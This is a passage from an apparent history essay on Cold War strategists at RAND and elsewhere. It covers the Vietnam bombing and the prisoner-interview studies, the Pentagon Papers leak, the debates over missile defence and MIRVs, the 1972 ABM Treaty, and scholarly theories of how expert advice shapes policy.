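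McNaughton's memoranda also show how little he came to expect from coercion. Three weeks after Rolling Thunder began, he listed "will-breaking strikes" on the North among the remedies that the administration had rejected, in *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965), a draft dated 24 March. According to *Time*, early that year he attributed 70 per cent of the American purpose to avoiding a humiliating defeat.

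Johnson had his own reasons for a limited campaign. Fear of Chinese intervention kept the B-52s largely away from the North for much of the war, according to *To Hanoi and Back*, the Air Force's official history. *No Good Choices*, an essay on the war and his domestic programme, argues that he also believed Congress would kill his social reforms if he backed away from Vietnam in 1965. Because he feared China's response to escalation and Congress's response to withdrawal, Johnson would probably have bombed gradually even if he had never heard of Schelling.

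Kaplan is right about the personal connection and the language, but there is little evidence that the theory caused the decision. The theory made a political compromise look like a strategy. But Schelling did not oppose the approach in print. In 1966 he considered how the campaign might be extended to China, and thought that nuclear weapons were "sure to be considered".

### What the prisoners told RAND

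A few weeks before the bombing, RAND had told McNaughton that the enemy would be hard to break. In April 1964 the Pentagon office he later headed had asked RAND to find out why people fought for the Viet Cong. Nobody had studied this systematically, partly because Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam's president until his overthrow in November 1963, had refused to let American researchers see prisoners.

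Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, two university professors who consulted for RAND, went to Saigon and recruited about twenty Vietnamese scholars. By December they had held 172 interviews, some as long as 25 hours. They began with a detailed questionnaire and coded the answers for statistical analysis, but found the material unsuited to this and switched to open conversation.

*Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* (Donnell, Pauker and Zasloff, 1965) drew on interviews with 145 people: 52 southern prisoners, 42 southerners who had gone north after 1954 and returned to fight, 31 defectors, 16 suspects and 4 northern prisoners.

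The older fighters believed they were finishing the war of independence they had begun against France. Younger ones had joined for reasons including injustice in their villages, a lack of schooling and fear of the government's draft. They lived on short rations and often had malaria, yet their morale seemed to be rising. When interviewers asked whether either side was getting tired, a typical answer was "Yes, and it's not our side." Some claimed that when bombs or shells killed one innocent peasant, ten others rose in his place. Donnell and colleagues thought they had too little evidence on that point to draw a firm conclusion.

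Zasloff and Donnell briefed General William Westmoreland, the American commander, in December 1964. Mai Elliott, who had interviewed prisoners for the project, described the reaction in her history of RAND's work on the war (discussed in Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010, *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia*). Westmoreland asked whether the Viet Cong believed in God. His staff could not understand why peasants were so angry with people offering them roads and electricity.

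In Washington the next month, McNaughton and his deputy, Henry Rowen of the bomber base study, listened in silence. Rowen remembered saying that they seemed to have joined the side that was going to lose, and McNaughton agreed. Neither man could use the finding, because it offered the administration no alternative to escalation.

### Gouré's more useful finding

Guy Pauker, who had helped write the first report, wanted RAND to produce something officials could act on. He proposed asking what frightened the Viet Cong instead of what made them fight. Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on the Soviet Union, took over the project. His alarming reports on Soviet civil defence had delighted the Air Force. After a short visit and a quick look through the existing interviews, Gouré concluded that the Viet Cong feared American air power above all. Martini and colleagues report that RAND's budget for Vietnam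 rose almost immediately from $100,000 to $1 million, with much of the new money coming from the Air Force.

Gouré's team had a larger body of interviews, about 450 in 1965. *Some Findings of the Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Study* (Goure, Russo and Scott, 1966) reported that fighters dreaded aircraft, especially the B-52s, whose bombs had destroyed tunnels three to six metres underground. Most of those interviewed expected the government to win. Villagers tended to blame the Viet Cong for an air attack if Viet Cong troops had been in the village or had fired first; otherwise they blamed the government or the Americans. No one interviewed said they had joined the Viet Cong because of the bombing.

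Prisoners and defectors have reasons to please the people holding them, so a captive who says his own side is winning is more believable than one who praises his captors' weapons. The fear they reported was probably real, but frightened soldiers can keep fighting. Goure and colleagues themselves noted that the Viet Cong had grown through conscription, that its organisation was largely intact, and that their interviews could not show how the war was going.

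These cautions did little to limit the study's appeal. Gouré regularly briefed McNamara, Congress and the press, and Walt Rostow, an adviser to Johnson, drew on his work for the president's optimistic speeches. Gouré's interviews gave officials a reason to continue what they were already doing. They cannot have prompted Rolling Thunder, since most took place after it began.

Other RAND researchers who knew the interviews protested that Gouré was misreading them. Konrad Kellen, whom RAND asked to review the evidence, wrote to him in September 1966 asking whether anyone could guarantee that villagers would not join the Viet Cong after being bombed. Gus Shubert, a RAND manager, went to Saigon and found Gouré's methods shabby and his staff demoralised. Even Westmoreland thought Gouré too optimistic. RAND withdrew him from Vietnam in April 1967, about two years after he began briefing on the benefits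 of bombing.

Others continued the interviews. In *Two Analytical Aids for Use with the Rand Interviews*, Denton (1967) coded some of the answers for statistical analysis after all. By December 1968 RAND had conducted about 2,400 interviews, which filled some 62,000 pages, according to the University of Miami Special Collections' *Rand Interviews in Vietnam collection*.

RAND researchers did not always write what their clients wanted. Gerald Hickey criticized a favourite Pentagon programme in 1962 and stayed on the payroll longer than any other RAND researcher in Vietnam. Clients' preferences had more effect on what happened to a report after it was written, so the government could hear mostly from analysts who agreed with it even if every analyst was honest. In 1966 David Mozingo wrote a paper anticipating that Hanoi could launch an offensive in the South. It went through so many reviews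 that he believed RAND did not want it to get out, and RAND released it only after the Tet offensive of 1968 had proved him right. Stephen Hosmer's report of April 1970 predicted a bloodbath if the United States withdrew. Colleagues found its reasoning badly flawed, but the Pentagon declassified it within a month and gave it to the press.

### Ellsberg, the letter and the leak

Daniel Ellsberg had worked on the control of nuclear weapons at RAND and helped draft McNamara's guidance for the revised nuclear war plan in 1961. In August 1964 he became McNaughton's assistant and worked on the plans for bombing the North. He then spent two years in Vietnam and returned to RAND in 1967 convinced that American policy was failing.

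That year McNamara ordered the secret history that became known as the Pentagon Papers. It took eighteen months and filled 47 volumes, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. Schelling's co-author Morton Halperin supervised the work. Ellsberg wrote part of it and read the whole study at RAND in 1969. As The New York Times later reported, it showed that the administration had begun bombing the North although its own intelligence agencies doubted that this would make Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency. Ellsberg had assumed for years that presidents needed better private advice, but the study persuaded him that they had often received good advice and escalated anyway.

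In October 1969 Daniel Ellsberg began taking volumes of the Pentagon Papers out of RAND to photocopy them, with help from Anthony Russo, a former RAND analyst and one of Gouré's co-authors. The same month Ellsberg, Kellen and four colleagues published a letter calling for complete American withdrawal within a year. Four other RAND researchers replied with their own letter. The historian Edwin Moise points out in the roundtable that the six who called for withdrawal had done considerably more work on Vietnam than the four who replied.

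Most of RAND's staff were furious with the six. Until then, hawks and doves had eaten lunch together. Melvin Gurtov, who signed the letter, recalled that RAND tolerated dissent as long as it stayed secret and private. His critics compared RAND to a lawyer who owes loyalty to a client, and accused the six of endangering the Air Force's money. The comparison was partly fair, since officials were unlikely to confide in advisers who might denounce them in the newspapers. But RAND's client, unlike most lawyers' clients, was sending other people to war, and those people had no access to the advice.

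Ellsberg first tried to interest senators in the study, then gave it to *The New York Times*, which began publishing it on 13 June 1971. The government charged him and Russo with crimes including theft and espionage. A judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

Vietnam had taken up only a small part of RAND's research, but Elliott writes that the leak seemed for a while to threaten RAND's existence. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird ordered the Air Force to take custody of the classified documents at RAND. Rowen, RAND's president and a friend of Ellsberg's, soon left the job. RAND had always depended on officials' willingness to share secrets with civilians they did not command, and Ellsberg's leak gave those officials a reason to distrust RAND's other analysts.

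## Missile defence and the 1972 treaties

In May 1972, President Richard Nixon went to Moscow and signed two nuclear agreements with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, nearly banned missiles that shoot down incoming missiles. The other froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. Many arms controllers consider the agreements the high point of the work that began at RAND and Endicott House. The ABM Treaty was based on the idea that Americans and Russians would both be safer if neither government defended its cities, which was hard to explain to voters.

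### Why a defence could be dangerous

Nobody in the 1960s knew how to build a defence that would stop every missile, and an imperfect defence works best against a small attack. If two countries have 1,000 missiles each and one can shoot down 200, then 800 get through when the other launches all its missiles. But if the defended country strikes first and destroys 800 missiles on the ground, it can shoot down the 200 fired in retaliation, so its defence saves its cities only if it starts the war.

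The same thing happens to Ellsberg's critical risk. In the earlier example, a government expected to lose 60 units if it struck first and 100 if the enemy did, so it had reason to strike once it thought an attack more than 60 per cent likely. A thin defence might cut the 60 to 30 but the 100 only to 90. The threshold would then fall to 33 per cent, and the enemy, knowing this, would also have more reason to strike first.

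ABMs around missile silos have the opposite effect, because they help the owner retaliate. By Schelling's standard, the same interceptor could be good or bad depending on what it protected. According to *The emergence of cooperation*, most senior American officers thought this kind of theory odd, because it seemed to imply that the country should perhaps leave its cities undefended even if it learnt how to defend them.

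### What a defence would cost

A simpler objection was that the enemy could cancel out a defence by buying more missiles. Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general in the Pentagon's research office, estimated the costs in 1964. In *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), Kent recalls declining to join a study group meant to "look at" 18 nuclear issues because he thought it would produce nothing useful. His boss, Harold Brown, eventually told him to do the work himself.

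Kent's team covered a map of the United States with circles five miles in radius, roughly the area a one-megaton bomb would destroy, and ranked the circles by population. The two most populous were in Manhattan. The team assumed that the Soviet planner would always aim where a missile would do the most harm, and could change the attack to suit any American defences.

The United States could save lives in five ways: fallout shelters, ABMs, attacks on Soviet missiles and bases, submarine hunting, and defences against bombers. For each, the team plotted the number of survivors against the money spent. In the best mix, the last million dollars spent on each saves the same number of people, since otherwise the planner could save more by moving money from one to another. Keeping 70 per cent of Americans alive would cost $28 billion, including $12.8 billion for ABMs.

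The published study priced the Soviet attacking force at $37 billion, which made defence look cheaper than offence. But the team had converted roubles at the official rate, which overstated the cost of Soviet missiles. When the team assumed that these missiles cost about as much as similar American ones, the defender had to spend about $2 for every dollar the Soviet Union spent to keep 70 per cent of the population alive, and probably $6 to keep 90 per cent alive.

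At those rates, if the Soviet Union spent another $5 billion on missiles, the United States would have to spend another $10 billion to stay at 70 per cent, or $30 billion, more than half of its defence budget, to stay at 90 per cent. A war would then kill as many Americans as it would have before either side spent the money.

The result depended on the Soviet Union choosing to respond, and on a correction to the exchange rate that reversed the published answer. The American economy was also about twice the size of the Soviet one, so a ratio of two to one would have strained both countries about equally. But 70 per cent survival still meant some 60 million dead, and McNamara doubted that any government could sustain a policy with that goal. According to Kent, McNamara said the United States would probably not win such a race and should instead negotiate a treaty to limit nationwide defences,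 which might lead to limits on offensive weapons. The Pentagon dropped "limiting damage" from its statement of strategic objectives that year.

Kent joined RAND only after he retired, but he had already used the kind of systems analysis that Hitch and Enthoven brought to the Pentagon and, like Wohlstetter, had used it against his own service's wishes. An Air Force general on the study complained to LeMay that Kent was "selling the Air Force down the river". LeMay opened a meeting about the charge by announcing that he meant to demote Kent to colonel.

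The general wanted the United States to buy two warheads for every Soviet silo, while insisting that each had a 0.9 chance of destroying it. Kent replied that a second warhead would then add only 0.09 to the chance of success. Under Kent's own estimate of 0.6, it would add 0.24, so the general's higher estimate weakened his case for buying two. LeMay understood the argument, and Kent was not demoted for making it.

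### Assured destruction as a ceiling

McNamara had already begun retreating from the no-cities doctrine in 1963, so Kent's study probably confirmed his change of mind more than it caused it. His new standard, assured destruction, required American forces to be able to destroy a set share of Soviet population and industry after an attack on the United States. He first set the shares at a quarter to a third of the population and two-thirds of industry. By 1968 he had lowered them to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry.

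No one knew how many deaths would deter a Soviet leader, so the Pentagon chose a level of destruction near the point where extra weapons would add little. It estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of industry. Another 400 would raise those figures only to 39 and 77 per cent, because they would fall on smaller towns.

McNamara could use assured destruction to limit the budget. The Air Force could always find another Soviet target, but it could not easily argue that 1,000 Minuteman missiles were too few to meet the standard. The United States stopped at 1,054 land-based missiles. The standard governed how many weapons McNamara bought but not where officers aimed them, and the war plan still included attacks on Soviet forces.

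Donald Brennan, who had edited the *Daedalus* issue on arms control, disliked the idea of deliberately leaving both populations exposed. He supported missile defence and gave mutual assured destruction its mocking abbreviation, MAD.

### Taking the argument to Moscow

The Soviet Union was building anti-ballistic missiles around Moscow, and had first paraded its interceptor, which NATO called Galosh, in November 1964. American scientists tried to talk their Soviet colleagues out of the project. In early 1964 Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race in Udaipur, India, at one of the Pugwash conferences, which were private meetings of scientists from East and West. A Soviet-American study group run by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten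 years.

President Johnson proposed talks on strategic arms to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, in January 1967. They met that June in Glassboro, New Jersey, where Kosygin changed the subject whenever Johnson raised strategic arms, according to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016). McNamara himself argued against missile defences. He later remembered Kosygin replying angrily that defence was moral and offence immoral.

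Kosygin had no authority from the Politburo to bargain, and Soviet leaders did not want to negotiate until they had caught up. The Americans expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 long-range missile launchers by the middle of 1968. A year after Glassboro, with that build-up well advanced, Kosygin wrote that he was ready to exchange views. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. When the Americans proposed very low limits on ABMs in April 1970, the Soviets accepted the principle immediately, as Maurer (2018) recounts in *The Purposes of Arms Control*.

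Parity explains why the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate, but not why it gave up a kind of weapon that its premier had warmly defended. *The emergence of cooperation* traces how the American idea reached Moscow through the scientists' meetings, but also lists other motives. Soviet leaders believed the United States had a strong technological lead, saw a new generation of American missiles coming, wanted formal recognition as equals, and hoped to save money. A government worried about American technology had good reason to stop an ABM race even if it did not believe that defences were destabilising. Maurer calls the evidence on Soviet motives limited and mixed, and it supports little more than the conclusion that the scientists gave Soviet officials a respectable argument for stopping the race.

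### The fight over Safeguard

In January 1967 Johnson asked all the past and current presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors whether the United States should build a defence against a Soviet missile attack. *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty 1972) reports that they all said no, though a minority favoured a thin system against China. That September, three months after Glassboro, McNamara announced such a system, called Sentinel, in a speech that mostly argued against a larger one. Johnson had feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back while the Soviet Union built defences.

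Congress approved the first funding with little debate. The public noticed some months later, when the Army began acquiring land near Boston, Chicago and other cities for nuclear-armed interceptors. Residents protested, joined by scientists who had opposed the system inside the government, many of whom had since left office.

In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment but would begin by protecting Minuteman silos. It was to have 12 sites, starting with two. On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote for the administration.

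Wohlstetter had testified for Safeguard that April, consistent with his efforts since 1951 to protect American bombers and missiles from surprise attack. In 1954 he and Hoffman had predicted that shelters alone would be enough only until about the end of the 1960s, because missiles would become more accurate. Wohlstetter now thought that time had come. Zarate and Sokolski reprint his calculation that by 1976 or 1977 a force of 500 SS-9s, the largest Soviet missiles, could destroy about 95 per cent of the Minutemen.

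He assumed that each SS-9 would carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles or MIRVs. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist then at MIT, and Ralph Lapp, a physicist who wrote for the public, had reached much more comforting figures:

| | Wohlstetter | Rathjens | Lapp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-9s used | 500 | 500 | 250 of 333 |
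| Warheads on each | three of 5 megatons | four of 1 megaton | three of 5 megatons |
| Chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo | about 99% | about 60% | very high |
| Tactics | re-aims missiles to replace known failures | no replacement of failures | two warheads at each silo attacked |
| Minutemen surviving | 5% | 25% | 76% |

Lapp's hypothetical attack was poorly planned, because it held back a quarter of the SS-9s and sent two warheads to silos that a single warhead would almost certainly have destroyed. Rathjens's estimate that 25 per cent of the silos would survive was harder to dismiss. It assumes that two warheads go to each silo and that each warhead has an even chance of destroying it, after allowing for failures.

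Wohlstetter showed that Rathjens had misread a chart and assumed silos two-thirds stronger than the official estimate. With the correct strength and the larger Soviet warheads, 16 per cent of the silos would survive. To get down to 5 per cent, Wohlstetter also had to assume that Soviet crews could tell which missiles had failed and quickly re-aim others at the same targets. Doty thought such a scheme would be very expensive and almost impossible to make reliable.

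Whether or not Rathjens's figure was right, opponents of Safeguard could argue that submarines and bombers could still devastate the Soviet Union even if every Minuteman were lost. They also doubted that Safeguard could protect the silos. In Doty's account, it would have helped only against a force of about 500 SS-9s, the number Wohlstetter had chosen. Plenty of Minutemen would survive a much smaller force without Safeguard, and a much larger force would overwhelm it. A Soviet government that wanted to defeat the system could wait and build more missiles.

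Wohlstetter answered the last point by arguing that the arms race his opponents feared was not happening. American spending on strategic forces had fallen from $11.3 billion in fiscal 1962 to a proposed $8 billion for 1970, and by considerably more after inflation. He also noticed that critics assumed the Russians were backward when they judged the danger to Minuteman, but assumed the Chinese were very advanced when they judged whether ABMs would work. Some critics wanted to protect the missiles by launching them when radar warned of an attack, which he thought would make a nuclear war by mistake more likely.

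The Soviet Union stopped at about 300 SS-9s and never deployed them with MIRVs. It did put MIRVs on newer missiles from the mid-1970s, so Wohlstetter was wrong about the weapon and the date but right about the direction of Soviet technology.

### An inquiry into the arithmetic

After the vote Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, a professional body for people who analyse decisions mathematically, to investigate his opponents' conduct. The society's report filled the whole September 1971 issue of its journal. It largely upheld his calculations and criticised Rathjens for errors and biased assumptions. Five of the twelve members of the society's council objected to the society judging individuals.

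*Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972) contains 19 letters about the report. Douglas Brooks, an analyst from Maryland, called the published criticism disgraceful because the people it criticised did not belong to the society. Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, replied that statisticians may criticise bad statistics by people who are not statisticians. Brooks also argued that the committee had studied the wrong question. He said Congress needed to know whether enough of the whole American force would survive, and that the difference between the Minuteman calculations hardly mattered by comparison.

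Edie said the committee knew this but had to limit its work somewhere. Because it considered only the survival of Minuteman, it judged the part of the debate on which Wohlstetter was strongest and left out most of his opponents' arguments. Doty, who was not neutral himself, reported that nearly every expert he knew who supported ABMs approved of the report and every expert who opposed them disliked it.

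Both sides in the 1969 Senate debate on missile defence wanted a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. RAND's central idea was therefore no longer in dispute, but agreement on it didn't settle how the Senate should vote. The strategists now disagreed about Soviet intentions, future technology and how many surviving weapons were enough.

### What the treaties said

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one at a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It banned nationwide defences and the testing of ABMs based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each side would use its own satellites to check on the other, which avoided the old dispute over inspectors. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if its "supreme interests" were in danger.

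The interim agreement, the other product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), dealt with launchers. Kieninger gives these figures, including an estimate of warheads that Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, sent to Governor Ronald Reagan of California:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Launchers on submarines | 656 | 740 |
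| Warheads in 1972, by Haig's estimate | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |

Each side could add submarine launchers, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, if it retired older missiles. The agreement limited neither bombers nor the number of warheads on a missile. Critics in Washington complained that it allowed the Soviet Union more launchers. The administration answered that the United States had more warheads, but this argument would hold only until the Soviet Union had MIRVs too.

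### Stability or advantage

In public, the Nixon administration used the strategists' terms. David Trachtenberg, a critic of arms control, cites official statements that SALT would "provide for a more stable strategic balance" in *Overselling and Underperforming* (2021). Henry Kissinger, now Nixon's national security adviser, made the same argument McNamara had put to Kosygin when he told senators in June 1972 that it would be extremely dangerous for either side to seek an advantage by "creating a defense to blunt the other side's retaliatory capability".

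Less than three weeks before he signed, Nixon said privately of SALT, "I couldn't care less about it." Kissinger had written to him in 1969 that an agreement might preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative at the talks, says that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal to ease relations with Moscow, the policy known as détente, and cared little about its details.

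Maurer gives the fullest explanation of why the Nixon administration signed a treaty that seems to follow Schelling's ideas. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, wanted to ban ABMs because they thought them destabilising. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to build them because they expected American electronics to produce a better system than the Soviet one. After the tied vote, Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not fund all 12 sites in the near future, so they decided to try to limit the Soviet Union to two, the number Congress had approved.

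When it later seemed the Senate might pay for four sites to defend missiles, the Pentagon demanded four American sites for each Soviet one. It then proposed thousands of small interceptors beside American silos while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow site. Nixon and Kissinger refused, because the Soviet Union would never have agreed. Laird's side did get permission to keep testing, freedom to research new kinds of ABM, and the clause that let the United States leave the treaty. In *Competitive Arms Control*, Maurer argues more generally that American leaders used the talks to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was ahead.

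Brendan Green's book *The Revolution that Failed* tries to explain why governments wanted to compete at all, even though many theorists hold that further competition is pointless once both sides can retaliate. Green's chapter *The Delicacy of the Nuclear Balance* (2020) returns to Wohlstetter's six hurdles, any of which can defeat a retaliatory force. If the balance was that delicate, a government could hope to gain from better technology, or fear that its rival would, and the arms race of the 1970s was less irrational than it looked.

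MIRVs are the best test of whether stability theory guided the negotiators. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, one side fires 500, and each warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo. With single warheads, the attacker destroys 250 missiles and has 500 left against the other side's 750. With three warheads on each missile, it destroys 625 and has 500 left against 375, so both sides have a reason to shoot first.

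Smith proposed banning MIRVs as well as ABMs in 1969, while satellites and radar could still detect the tests. He warned that an agreement that left some weapons free would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon and Kissinger kept testing because they expected to stay ahead. The ABM Treaty largely removed the main public reason for MIRVs, which was to penetrate Soviet ABMs, but the programme continued. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year. The United States later spent heavily on more accurate missiles, including the MX and the Trident D-5, as *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts.

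The essay also discusses why the ABM Treaty was necessary. Few American experts thought Galosh would work, so the United States could have let the Soviet Union waste money on it. But military planners do not usually assume that an enemy's weapon will fail, and the United States had first reacted to Galosh by developing MIRVs.

The arms controllers' advice on ABMs prevailed over a plan for 12 sites. Their reasoning influenced the treaty largely through the Senate, which had become doubtful after people near Boston and Chicago protested. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, concludes from his research on several protest movements that they can put arms control on the agenda but have little influence on the details once serious negotiations begin. Here the protests came early enough to affect the American opening offer. The arms controllers gave equally clear advice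 on MIRVs, but Nixon ignored it, and no comparable public revolt made those weapons hard to fund.

### What became of the treaties

The interim agreement expired in 1977, though both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated a successor. A 1974 protocol had cut each side's ABM allowance to one site. The United States opened its site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it within months, while the Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. By the late 1990s many American conservatives thought ABM technology was ready and the ABM Treaty had served its purpose. Russia refused to amend it, and President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, which it did six months later. Limits on offensive weapons continued under later treaties, the last being New START, signed in 2010. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the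 Biden administration and Russia extended New START for five years in 2021. The treaty allowed no second extension, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. By then President Donald Trump had ordered work on a missile defence for the whole United States, which the ABM Treaty would have prohibited.

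## What the cases show about how the strategists gained influence

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, while McNamara's plan to spare cities lasted about a year as declared American doctrine. Analysts with good access to officials had argued for both. The table compares all seven episodes.

| Episode | Idea | Sponsor's interest | Route to decision-makers | What changed | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
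| Bomber bases, 1951–59 | A force must survive an attack in order to deter one | The Air Force wanted its bombers to survive at a bearable cost | Briefings and secret reports to the Air Staff | SAC moved its main bases home and adopted many protective measures | Growth of the Soviet stockpile |
| Stability, 1958 | Judge both sides' weapons by the temptation to strike first | Slight: RAND issued the paper as spare-time work | Circulated drafts, then a book | The vocabulary of strategists and later of officials | RAND's R-290 already had much of the reasoning |
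| Accidental war, 1958–63 | Fail-safe orders, coded locks, quick contact with the enemy | The Air Force feared a detonation; Kennedy wanted control of weapons in Europe | RAND briefings, weapons laboratories, Congress | Two-person rule, locks in Europe, hotline | Sandia's switch, Agnew's visit to Europe, the Cuban crisis |
| Arms control, 1960–63 | Enemies can cooperate without trust | Foundations and science advisers wanted better preparation for talks | Seminar members who joined Kennedy's administration | How officials justified weapons and treaties | Humphrey, McCloy and public fear of fallout |
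| Limited war and sparing cities, 1954–64 | Fit the threat to the attack | The Air Force wanted accurate missiles; McNamara wanted choices | RAND analysts in the Pentagon | More options in the war plan | The Army's own campaign, and Berlin |
| Vietnam, 1964–71 | Gradual bombing as bargaining | Johnson wanted a middle course; the Air Force wanted evidence for air power | McNaughton, and Gouré's briefings | The language of the bombing plans | Johnson's fear of China and of Congress |
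| Missile defence, 1964–72 | Defending cities is costly and invites a first strike | McNamara wanted a limit on spending | Pentagon studies, Senate hearings, scientists' meetings | The ABM Treaty | Local protests and Soviet fear of American technology |

Factors other than the analysts' advice can explain a good part of every result, but they explain the pressure to act better than the form the action took. The threat of Soviet bombs explains why SAC moved its bombers home, but not why it chose a cheaper arrangement than a huge tanker fleet. Protesters near Boston and Chicago made missile defence hard to fund, but few of them asked for a treaty that left both countries' cities open to attack.

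### Adler's four stages

In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler made the most ambitious case for the strategists' influence. He treated them as an epistemic community, a network of experts that governments turn to under uncertainty. His article appeared in a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. In that issue's opening essay, *Introduction*, Haas (1992) wrote that members of such a community share values, beliefs about what causes what, tests of valid knowledge, and a policy project.

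In Haas's theory, officials who do not understand a problem cannot tell where their country's interest lies, so they consult people who seem to understand it. The experts' interpretation then shapes what the officials want. If the experts also get posts in government, their views become part of its routine and may outlast the original reason for consulting them.

Nuclear war suited this theory unusually well because nobody had fought one with weapons on both sides. Leaders' expectations had to come from models, and the experts supplied the models. Adler described four stages:

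1. Innovation: the experts develop a new understanding of the problem.
2. Selection: a government adopts it as a basis for policy.
3. Diffusion: the understanding spreads to other countries, including the rival.
4. Retention: agreements, institutions and habits keep it in use.

Adler described the experts as several factions that disagreed on some questions but had enough common ground to oppose their rivals, who included strategists hoping to win a nuclear war. This helps explain how Wohlstetter and Wiesner could both belong to the world of arms control and take opposite sides on Safeguard. It also makes his theory harder to test, because almost any outcome could be partly credited to a community loose enough to include both men.

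Of the seven cases, only missile defence clearly went through all four stages. The bomber base study passed the first two, but SAC could move its bombers without Soviet agreement. The idea of a hotline reached Moscow quickly, though a crisis did more to spread it than any theory did. McNamara selected the plan to spare cities and then dropped it, and the Soviet Union never accepted it. In Vietnam, the government selected a theory of bargaining that its opponent did not share.

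The evidence that American ideas about arms control spread to the Soviet Union is mixed. RAND's own specialists on Soviet strategy noted in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners seemed to have no interest in technical arms control. According to a later study that Adler cites, Western delegates at the 1958 Geneva talks had often expected to convince their opponents by logical argument. In 1964 and 1965, Soviet articles began to discuss a change of military doctrine. By then American scientists were presenting the case against missile defence to Soviet colleagues, but Khrushchev also fell from power in October 1964, and the new leadership had its own reasons to review doctrine.

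Schelling gave a more modest account of the change in American thinking when he testified to a House subcommittee in March 1969. He said people's thinking had changed since the start of the decade, partly because technology required it and partly because they had been "thinking and talking and writing and holding hearings". He described concern for the vulnerability of retaliatory forces as the main standard for both choosing weapons and designing agreements.

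That standard has outlasted the agreements, and people have evidently kept using it for decades after governments stopped acting on it. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, used it in November 2026 against President Trump's plan for a national missile defence. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, point out that the expiry of New START left nuclear arsenals without enforceable limits for the first time since the 1970s, and that China may have 1,500 warheads by 2035, which they say makes treaties between two countries inadequate.

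Haas thought experts' influence depended heavily on the distribution of power, and another study in the issue found that experts could settle matters only in areas removed from ordinary politics. He also excluded some kinds of advice from the theory. He wrote that officials need an epistemic community to explain physical or social processes, not to guess at others' intentions or the probability of particular events. The strategists offered both explanations of this kind, such as their calculations of blast and missile accuracy, and guesses, such as Wohlstetter's view of what a desperate Soviet leader might do.

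### Reasons for decisions already made

Bruce Kuklick, a historian at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the strategists had much less effect. In his book *Blind Oracles* (2006), which covers thinkers from the diplomat George Kennan to Henry Kissinger, he argued that politicians mostly made decisions for political reasons and then used whatever expert ideas helped justify them. He considered the experts' claims to scientific knowledge weak and thought people in power paid little attention to their theories.

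The fight over missile defence provides some good evidence for Kuklick's view. Time's *The ABM* reported the joke that Sentinel was a defence against American Republicans, and judged that domestic politics had counted at least as much in Johnson's decision as anything abroad. Wiesner, who opposed the system, admitted to the magazine that analysts lacked vital data and picked numbers to make "whatever point serves our purpose". Officials also did not always need the analysts' agreement. According to Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), officials publicly misrepresented the confidential advice they received on Sentinel and then on Safeguard.

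The two camps also swapped positions on nuclear deterrence. In *The Politics of ABM*, Wildavsky (1969) observed that supporters of missile defence, who had tended to believe in deterrence, were now challenging it, while opponents on the left, who had been sceptical of it, had become devoted to it. Many people seem to have chosen a side before they settled on an argument for it.

Kuklick's view does not fit the bomber bases well, because SAC already had a plan and RAND argued against it. It also overlooks that critics can later use the reasons a government gives in public. In 1967 McNamara said there were only "marginal grounds" for building Sentinel, using the strategists' argument to limit a programme that Johnson wanted for other purposes. Time later wrote that the speech had been an arsenal for the system's critics ever since. The argument did not stop Johnson, but two years later it helped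 half the Senate to vote against Nixon.

### Wilson's charge

Benjamin Wilson, who traced Schelling's idea of stability to Keynesian economics, believes that the experts had great influence and that it did harm. In *Strange stability* (2025), he argues that they helped keep the arms race going while claiming to restrain it. The book covers scientific advisers as well as strategists, and its best-known examples are physicists.

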